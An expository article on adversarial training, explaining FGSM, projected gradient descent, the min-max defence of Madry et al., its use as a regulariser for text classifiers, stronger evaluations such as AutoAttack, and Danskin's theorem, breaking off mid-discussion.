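# Adversarial training in deep networks: the PGD defence of Madry et al., its use in text classification, and the cost in accuracy

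## What adversarial training is and where it came from

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning classifier to inputs that have been altered, within a fixed limit, to make it fail. At each step, the training procedure looks for a small change to a training image or text that raises the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the right answer despite the change. Researchers have used the technique either to protect a classifier against an attacker or to make it more accurate on unaltered inputs. The best-known version for images, from 2017, serves the first purpose, while a version for text from 2016 serves only the second. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, judges from the empirical evidence that adversarial training is the most effective way to obtain robust classifiers, though as a defence it tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

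### Classifiers and the gradient of the loss

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so $x$ holds 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and the labels are the digits 0 to 9. A neural network with weights $\theta$ computes a probability $p(y \mid x; \theta)$ for each label $y$ and returns the most probable label.

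The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how bad that output is when the correct label is $y$. It is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x; \theta)$, which is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training uses gradient descent to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

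Backpropagation can just as quickly compute the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the input. For an image, it has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Ordinary training doesn't use this gradient, but an attacker can use it to choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel to increase the loss.

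### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported them in deep networks. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network $f$ output $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

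$\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $r$, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixels within their legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, which worked on every sample and every network they tried. They printed altered photographs that were barely distinguishable from the originals, and the image network AlexNet classified all the altered versions as an ostrich. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), the group wanted to visualise what networks learn, and had instead expected the search to make visible changes to the objects or their backgrounds.

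Random noise does far less harm than tailored changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Tailored changes computed against one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Changes computed against a network trained on the first half caused only 5.9% errors in a network trained on the second, but enlarging them to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. An attacker who cannot inspect a network may therefore be able to prepare the attack on a substitute.

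Biggio and Roli object, with some reason, to dating the subject from this work. From 2004 onwards, researchers had shown that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. In 2013, Biggio and Roli's group had used gradient descent to evade support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks. The deep-network result startled people because such small changes were enough.

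### Budgets, threat models and two kinds of accuracy

To call a change small one needs a measure of size, and two are in common use. For a change $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any single entry, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length. For $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0)$, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.04 and the $\ell_2$ norm is 0.05. The inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, called the perturbation budget, form a ball around $x$ that is box-shaped under $\ell_\infty$ and round under $\ell_2$.

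The choice of norm matters a great deal for images with hundreds of pixels, though it hardly matters in three dimensions. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ but 2.8 in $\ell_2$, while turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in both. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 therefore allows only the first change and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 allows only the second, so a budget needs to be quoted with its norm. Typical $\ell_\infty$ budgets, which Robey also uses, are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A budget of 8/255 is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

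The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the trained weights, and can compute input gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and observe the answers, or build a substitute network and hope that examples that fool it also fool the target. Biggio and Roli add a grey-box case, where the attacker knows the kind of model but not its weights or training data. They also point out that even a black-box attacker knows something, such as that the inputs to an image classifier are pixels.

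A norm ball only crudely captures which images look the same to a person. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many brightness values by far more than 8/255, and nobody would notice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, therefore treats the ball as a way to make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible, not as a theory of perception.

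Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. Ideally, an input would count towards robust accuracy only if no change within the budget could make the model misclassify it. Robust accuracy defined this way can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. It is usually infeasible to compute for a large network, so experimenters run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on the ideal figure, and a stronger attack may give a lower one.

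Biggio and Roli describe a cautionary case from 2013, when Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. But the strategy was suited to attacking linear detectors, and when the same two researchers later used a gradient-based attack, they found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

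### The fast gradient sign method

Running L-BFGS for every training image was too slow to be practical. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster method, based on a theory of why adversarial examples exist.

If a model computes a linear score $w \cdot x$, changing $x$ by $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. When no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the score rises most if every entry has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight. This change, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, raises the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The sum grows with the number of inputs, while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the score rises by 7.84. If the signs of $\delta$ are chosen at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel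 and the score typically changes by 0.28.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs come close, because near-linear networks are easier to train. So they replaced the loss around $x$ by its straight-line approximation,

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \cdot \delta .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\delta$, and the second has the same form as the linear score, with the input gradient in place of $w$. The best change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget follows at once:

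$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. With an input gradient of $(0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$ and a budget of 0.1, the change is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ and the predicted rise in loss is 0.08. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the step follows the gradient itself, $\delta = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$ with $g = \nabla_x L$, as Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) explain in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. The text method uses this form. Either attack needs one gradient computation, but is only as good as the straight-line approximation. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack behind the 2017 defence, therefore takes many small steps.

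On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM made a network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The linear theory also explains why adversarial examples often fool more than one network, and does so better than the earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that these examples sit in rare pockets scattered finely through the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers, which suggests that the direction matters more than the exact position. Networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a direction that fools one will often fool another, though Goodfellow and colleagues did not think this explained every shared mistake.

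### Training on the examples

With a cheap attack in hand, Goodfellow and colleagues could put it inside the training loop. Their objective mixes the loss on the clean example with the loss on its FGSM counterpart:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

They set $\alpha = 0.5$ throughout. For each batch of images, the procedure computes the input gradients, builds the altered images, keeps the original labels, and updates the weights on the average of the losses on the original and altered images. Because the procedure builds new altered images from the current weights each time, the network cannot memorise a fixed set of attacks.

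Adversarial training cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another, so the gain came from the direction of the perturbation. Error on clean MNIST images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network with a different stopping rule averaged 0.782% over five runs. But 17.9% is the error under a one-step attack, so the lesson of the PDF detector applies to it.

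### Defence and regulariser

Those two results, fewer errors under attack and fewer errors on clean images, correspond to two different purposes, defence and regularisation. A defence succeeds if robust accuracy stays high under the strongest attack the threat model allows, and its users may accept lower clean accuracy in return. A regulariser keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training set, so that it does better on new data. It succeeds if clean accuracy rises, whether or not anyone attacks the model.

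One procedure can do both jobs, and we can see why in logistic regression, a linear classifier with labels $+1$ and $-1$. Its margin on an example $x$ with label $y$ is $y(w \cdot x + b)$, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $b$ is a constant offset. The worst change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ lowers that margin by exactly $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Training on the worst case therefore discourages large weights, much as the standard penalty $L^1$ weight decay does. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, unlike weight decay, the adversarial penalty fades once the model classifies an example with a large margin.

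Adversarial training was first used as a regulariser. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into training and brought the clean error of a small MNIST network below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone, although they saw the improvement only when they perturbed the network's internal layers as well as its input. In November 2015 Shaham and colleagues recast the method as robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that seeks the solution that performs best when the data take their worst values within a stated set. They trained only on altered images, finding each with a single gradient step, and clean accuracy still rose from 99.09% to 99.33% on MNIST and from 90.79% to 91.36% on CIFAR-10. These were small gains on small networks, and the larger defences that followed mostly reduced clean accuracy.

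In May 2016, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied the 2014 method to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Unlike an image, a word in its simplest numerical form cannot be changed slightly. That form is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the word's own place and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Networks for text therefore begin by replacing each word with a word embedding, a learned vector of a few hundred real numbers that can shift by any amount. Miyato and colleagues perturbed these embeddings. A shifted embedding corresponds to no actual word, and an attacker who types text presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so they offered the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier".

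Their setting was semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one. This suits text because documents are plentiful but labelling them takes human effort. One of their collections of film reviews had 9,596 labelled training examples and nearly eight million unlabelled ones. The FGSM objective needs the correct label to compute its loss, so it can use only the labelled examples. A variant called virtual adversarial training can also use the unlabelled ones, because it penalises changes in the model's own prediction instead.

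In June 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues introduced the defence for images in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They specified the set of changes that a network should withstand, then trained it against the worst change in that set that PGD could find. They placed this formulation in the tradition of robust optimisation, which they traced back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The text method came a year earlier and was developed independently of this work. Both methods build on the 2014 objective, which the text method uses as a regulariser and the image method uses as a defence.

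## Finding the worst perturbation: the min-max objective and projected gradient descent

### The objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the attacker's task and the defender's task as a single optimisation problem. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of allowed perturbations, for instance every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which images $x$ and their labels $y$ come. The defender looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

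$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The maximum is the loss on one image under the most harmful allowed change. Finding that change is the inner maximisation, the problem an attacker solves when the network's weights are fixed. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst loss over all images, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that average. Without the maximum, the formula would describe ordinary training. If a single gradient step replaces the maximum, the formula describes training on FGSM examples.

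A small $\rho$ would be a strong guarantee. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the worst loss for an image is below 0.69, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. Since $\rho$ is the average of these worst losses, it also limits how many images an attacker can break. With $\rho = 0.07$, the attacker could succeed on at most about one image in ten, because each of those images has a worst loss of at least 0.69.

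This guarantee covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget leaves out some harmless-looking changes, such as a one-pixel shift. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to compute $\rho$ for a large network. The loss has many peaks as a function of $\delta$, and a search can stop at a low one. The loss an attack reaches is therefore only a lower bound on the maximum, and a small loss may be due to a robust network or a weak attack.

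Mądry and colleagues found an example of a poor attack in earlier robust-optimisation work by Shaham and colleagues, which reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximisation with many small gradient steps. Mądry and colleagues took the basic procedure from a 2016 paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who had repeated FGSM with a small step size. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD works as follows.

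1. Start at a random point in the box of allowed images, by adding to each pixel of $x$ a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any pixel that has left its allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
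4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times, and use the final image as the attack.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Projection takes little computation for the usual budgets. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon = 0.3$, a pixel that starts at 0.5 may range from 0.2 to 0.8, and one that starts at 0.9 may range from 0.6 to 1, the maximum pixel value. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, projection scales any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ down to length $\epsilon$.

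Chan (2020), in lecture notes for Purdue University, derives the signed step by repeating FGSM's linear approximation at each new point. Each approximation then has to hold only over the short distance $\alpha$, not across the whole budget $\epsilon$.

For MNIST, Madry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 and 40 attack steps of 0.01 each. For CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8 and 7 steps of 2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The MNIST steps add up to 0.4, enough for a black pixel to cross its whole allowed range from 0 to 0.3. The CIFAR-10 steps add up to 14, slightly less than the 16-level width of a typical pixel's allowed range. These attacks need 40 gradient computations per image for MNIST and 7 for CIFAR-10, while FGSM needs one.

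### A worked example with two variables

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the attacker changes them by $a$ and $b$, each between $-1$ and 1, and the loss changes by

$$g(a,b) = 0.6a + 0.3b - ab.$$

The gradient of $g$ is $(0.6 - b,\; 0.3 - a)$. At the unaltered image, $(0,0)$, it equals $(0.6, 0.3)$. Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full budget, reaching $(1,1)$. The straight-line approximation predicts a gain of 0.9, but the loss changes by $0.6 + 0.3 - 1 = -0.1$. The attack slightly improves the classifier on this image because the approximation omits the term $-ab$, which is large and negative when both pixels increase together.

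PGD with steps of 0.25 avoids this by recomputing the gradient after each step. The run below also starts at $(0,0)$ instead of at a random point, to make the comparison direct.

| Step | Position $(a,b)$ | Gradient there | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.35, 0.05) | 0.16 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.20 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.35, −0.45) | 0.34 |
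| 4 | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.7) | 0.60 |
| 5 | (1, −0.25) | (0.85, −0.7) | 0.78 |
| 6 | (1, −0.5) | (1.1, −0.7) | 0.95 |
| 7 | (1, −0.75) | (1.35, −0.7) | 1.13 |
| 8 | (1, −1) | (1.6, −0.7) | 1.30 |

The first two steps follow the FGSM direction. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the second entry of the gradient has become negative, so the run begins to lower $b$. From the fifth step on, each gradient step raises $a$ above 1 and the projection returns it to 1. The run moves down the edge of the square and reaches $(1,-1)$ after eight steps, with a gain of 1.3, the largest anywhere in the square.

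A run from a different starting point can end at a different maximum. From $(-0.5, 0.5)$, the same procedure moves through $(-0.25, 0.75)$, $(-0.5, 1)$ and $(-0.75, 1)$ to the corner $(-1, 1)$, where the gain is 0.7. The gradient there is $(-0.4, 1.3)$, which points out of the square in both directions, so the run stays there. The corner is a second local maximum, where the gain is higher than at all neighbouring points but not the highest in the square. If the classifier gives a wrong answer once the loss has risen by 1, this run fails and the experimenter records the image as robust, although $(1,-1)$ would have caused a wrong answer.

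Experimenters guard against this with restarts. They run PGD from several random points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. In the example, with very small steps, every start with $b$ greater than $a + 0.3$ leads to the lesser corner. Those points fill 36% of the square, so one random start has a 36% chance of missing the best corner, but five independent starts have about a 0.6% chance of all missing it.

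Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, analysed an idealised version of PGD that follows the gradient itself in infinitely small steps. When the path reaches a face of the box, it drops the part of the gradient that points outwards and continues along the face, much like the run in the table. The loss never falls along this path, but the path may stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss rises in some directions, as at $(0.3, 0.6)$ in the example.

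### The loss around real images

Real images have hundreds or thousands of pixels, so one would expect any search of such a complicated function to fail. Earlier researchers had accepted this and settled for one-step approximations. Mądry and colleagues examined the function directly by running PGD many times on the same images, for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both with and without PGD training.

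Madry et al. first ran PGD 20 times per image from random starting points. The loss rose quickly, levelled off after a small number of steps, and ended at fairly similar values. They then took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started 100,000 runs on each, and continued every run until its loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. The PGD-trained networks showed the same concentration, at much lower losses.

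To check whether the runs had all climbed the same peak, Mądry and colleagues measured the distances between the end points. These were close to the distances between random points in the box. For an MNIST image with a budget of 0.3, random points are about 6.9 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, ignoring the limits on pixel values, while opposite corners of the box are 16.8 apart. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line from one end point to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the runs had found many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

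Some of these peaks lay in directions that the gradient at the original image would have ruled out. The same happens at the corner $(-1,1)$ in the worked example, where the straight-line approximation at $(0,0)$ predicts a change of $-0.3$ but the true change is $+0.7$.

If peaks usually have nearly equal heights, it matters little which one a run finds, and PGD becomes a dependable way to estimate the maximum. Mądry and colleagues compared this with the common belief that ordinary training works because the many local minima of the loss, as a function of the weights, have similar values. But the 100,000 runs, though a thorough search, covered only a handful of images. The box around an MNIST image also has $2^{784}$ corners, a number with 237 digits. Random starts find the peaks that attract runs from a large part of the box, so they could all miss a tall peak that attracts runs from only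 a very small part. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that such isolated maxima may exist.

### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the values and gradients of the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack will find significantly better maxima than PGD. If they are right, a network trained to withstand PGD also withstands every other first-order attack, including those nobody has designed yet.

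Mądry and colleagues compared robustness to first-order attacks with the way cryptographers define security. Anyone with unlimited time can break an ordinary cipher by trying every key. Cryptographers therefore call a cipher secure if no attacker can break it with a feasible amount of computation, defined as a number of steps that grows at most polynomially. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues accepted that a robust network may have adversarial examples, provided that no realistic attacker can find them. They defined a realistic attacker by its use of gradients rather than its computing time, because first-order methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning. They expected an attacker with less information, who can only query the network or attack a substitute, to do worse.

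The analogy is fairly loose. A cryptographic definition covers every algorithm that stays within the time limit, and cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. The first-order conjecture doesn't rest on any such problem. It also doesn't specify how much better a maximum must be to count as "significantly" better, or which version of PGD to compare against. These gaps matter when comparing the conjecture with experiments.

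### Attacks on the PGD-trained networks

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their networks. For *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they trained a network with PGD, released its weights in October 2017 after first keeping them secret, and listed the best white-box attacks submitted. One 100-step PGD run reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 random restarts reduced it to 89.62%. After nearly four years, the best attack on the list, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, 1.6 percentage points lower than PGD with restarts. On *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), accuracy was 47.04% after one 20-step PGD run, 45.21% with ten restarts, and 44.71% under the best attack submitted by August 2018.

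These results are the best support for the conjecture, but they also show that it cannot refer to a single run of PGD. On MNIST, the restarts made the network misclassify 290 images, out of 10,000, that it had still classified correctly after the first run. This can happen even when the losses are concentrated, because a small difference in loss can separate a right answer from a wrong one.

*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) introduced one of the stronger attacks on both lists. PGD attacks each image separately, whereas this attack computes the perturbations for a set of images jointly and adds a term to the objective that pushes the whole altered set away from the distribution of the original data. A single run reduced the accuracy of the public MNIST network from Mądry's group to about 90.5%, compared with about 92.5% for a single run of PGD. With 50 restarts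 for both attacks, the advantage on the secret network shrank to 0.8 points. The newer first-order attack therefore seems mostly to find the same weaknesses as PGD with fewer restarts.

### Networks on which PGD fails

Mądry and colleagues found concentrated losses in every network they examined, but others soon found networks without them. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied several defences that need little computation and act on a network's logits, the scores it gives each label before converting them into probabilities. One of these defences, logit squeezing, trains on noisy images and penalises large logits. They attacked an MNIST network trained this way and a PGD-trained one for comparison, using 1,000 test images and a budget of 0.3.

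| Attack | Logit squeezing | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| PGD, 200 steps of about 0.2, one start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| PGD, 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

Logit squeezing gives the loss so many local maxima that most PGD runs get stuck, which makes it look like a respectable defence under the usual attack settings. For a network trained with a related method, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images. On some images, only rare starting points led to a high loss. Whether the final losses concentrate therefore depends on the network, and experimenters have to check it for each new defence. The PGD-trained network held up far better, although more restarts and larger steps still lowered its accuracy by seven points.

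The attacks in this table are all versions of PGD, so one can fairly argue that logit squeezing never withstood PGD and that the conjecture still stands. But this makes the conjecture less useful in practice, since few experimenters run 10,000 restarts and none can know in advance how many will be enough.

### Better step sizes and better losses

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. A signed step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ however close the attack is to a peak in the loss, so a large step can jump back and forth across the peak, while a small one explores little of the box. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with steps of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the box. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns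 to the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

Cross-entropy is a flawed objective for an attack, partly because a higher loss need not mean a wrong answer. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other labels. The loss is 1.20, but the network is still right, because no other label exceeds 0.08. A second perturbation gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.5. The loss is only 0.80, but the network is now wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation.

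Cross-entropy can also leave an attack with no gradient to follow. Suppose the logits for three labels are 10, 7 and 5, and the first label is correct. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability of the correct label becomes so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, and PGD cannot move. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR,

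$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. It is positive only when the network is wrong. In the example it equals $-(10-7)/(10-5) = -0.6$, both before and after the multiplication.

Across 43 networks that other researchers had trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the best fixed-step version of PGD, which also used momentum, left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD left 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss lowered the average by four to five points, and adapting the step size lowered it by one or two. Some networks showed much larger differences. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 44.50% with DLR and five restarts.

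DLR attacks also use gradients, so the conjecture covers them. Their success shows that a network that withstands PGD on the cross-entropy loss can still be vulnerable to other first-order attacks. On the networks from Mądry's group, however, the choice of loss made little difference. *CIFAR10 challenge* lists an accuracy of 47.04% under PGD with cross-entropy and 47.76% under PGD with Carlini and Wagner's older logit-based loss. Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks of other kinds into AutoAttack, now the standard test, which reduced the same network's accuracy to 44.04%. For 13 of 49 networks, AutoAttack gave an accuracy more than ten points below the published figure. The conjecture holds much better for PGD-trained networks than for those produced by other defences.

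First-order attacks still differ in strength, even against networks trained with PGD-type methods. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a more recent adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. The network's accuracy was 70.28% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 68.23% with DLR. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR lowered it to 67.67% in about the same computing time. A version that targets wrong labels one after another lowered it to 67.29% but took seven times as long. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy was 44.06% with cross-entropy and 38.81% with the slower version, a difference of more than five points.

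### Attacks without gradients, and proofs

The conjecture leaves out attackers who do not use gradients, which Mądry and colleagues thought would be weaker. This was true for their CIFAR-10 network. Square Attack, the member of AutoAttack that searches by making random changes to the image and needs only the network's output scores, reduced accuracy to 53.10%, while the better version of Auto-PGD reduced it to 44.28%. On their MNIST network, Square Attack was stronger. With 5,000 queries per image, it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for both versions of Auto-PGD and 89.62% for PGD with 50 restarts. The advantage was only one or two percentage points, but it suggests that this network's gradients are a poor guide to some of its weak points.

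AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. RobustBench, an online leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a 2024 network that kept 72.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack that computed gradients using a smoother approximation of one step of the network lowered this to 68.94%.

Only a mathematical proof can supply a lower limit on a network's robustness. Mosbach and colleagues explain that researchers can derive such proofs for some networks, but the limits are usually too low to be useful unless the training procedure was designed to raise them, and in 2018 the methods did not yet scale to large image collections such as ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Carlini and co-workers that PGD training increased the size of the change needed to fool a network by a factor of 4.2. Croce and Hein report a much tighter limit for an MNIST network trained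 with such proofs in mind. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96% at a budget of 0.3, and the proof guarantees 93.32%, so no attack within that budget can lower accuracy by more than another 0.64 points.

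## Training the network on attacked inputs

### The training loop

PGD training runs the PGD attack on every batch of training images, then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

```
for each epoch
    for each batch of images x with labels y
        δ ← random numbers between −ε and ε
        repeat K times                        (inner maximisation)
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
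            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            δ ← δ clipped to the budget and the legal pixel range
        h ← gradient of the average L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
        θ ← θ − η · h                         (outer minimisation)
```

An epoch is one pass through the training set, $K$ is the number of attack steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The clean images are only starting points for the attack, whereas the 2014 objective gave half the weight to the loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues used no restarts during training, because the next epoch attacks the same image again from a new random point.

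When the loop computes $h$, it treats $\delta$ as a constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, justifies omitting the gradient term for how $\delta$ changes with $\theta$.

### Danskin's theorem

Take a toy loss with one weight and one pixel,

$$g(\theta,\delta) = 2\theta\delta - \delta^2, \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1.$$

For any $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, the worst perturbation is $\delta = \theta$ and the worst loss is $\theta^2$, which has a slope of 1 at $\theta = 0.5$. At that point, the training loop would find $\delta = 0.5$, hold it fixed and differentiate $g$ with respect to $\theta$ alone, which gives $2\delta = 1$. The two slopes agree because $g$ is flat in $\delta$ at its maximum, so a tiny shift in the worst perturbation makes almost no difference to the loss.

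For a network, let $g(\theta,\delta) = L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ be the loss on one image and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} g(\theta,\delta)$ the worst loss. The theorem has three conditions. The set $\mathcal{S}$ must be closed and bounded, as a norm ball is. The loss must be differentiable in $\theta$ for every allowed $\delta$, and its gradient must vary continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. Then, if the weights move in a direction $d$, the worst loss changes at the rate

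$$\phi'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} d\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. If there is only one, the gradient of $\phi$ is simply $\nabla_\theta g$ at that perturbation. This is the $h$ in the loop, and a small step against it lowers the worst loss.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two ways in which their networks depart from the theorem. One is that the networks contain ReLU and max-pooling units, which have kinks where the gradient jumps. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$, so it has a kink at zero. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several values and has similar kinks. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one.

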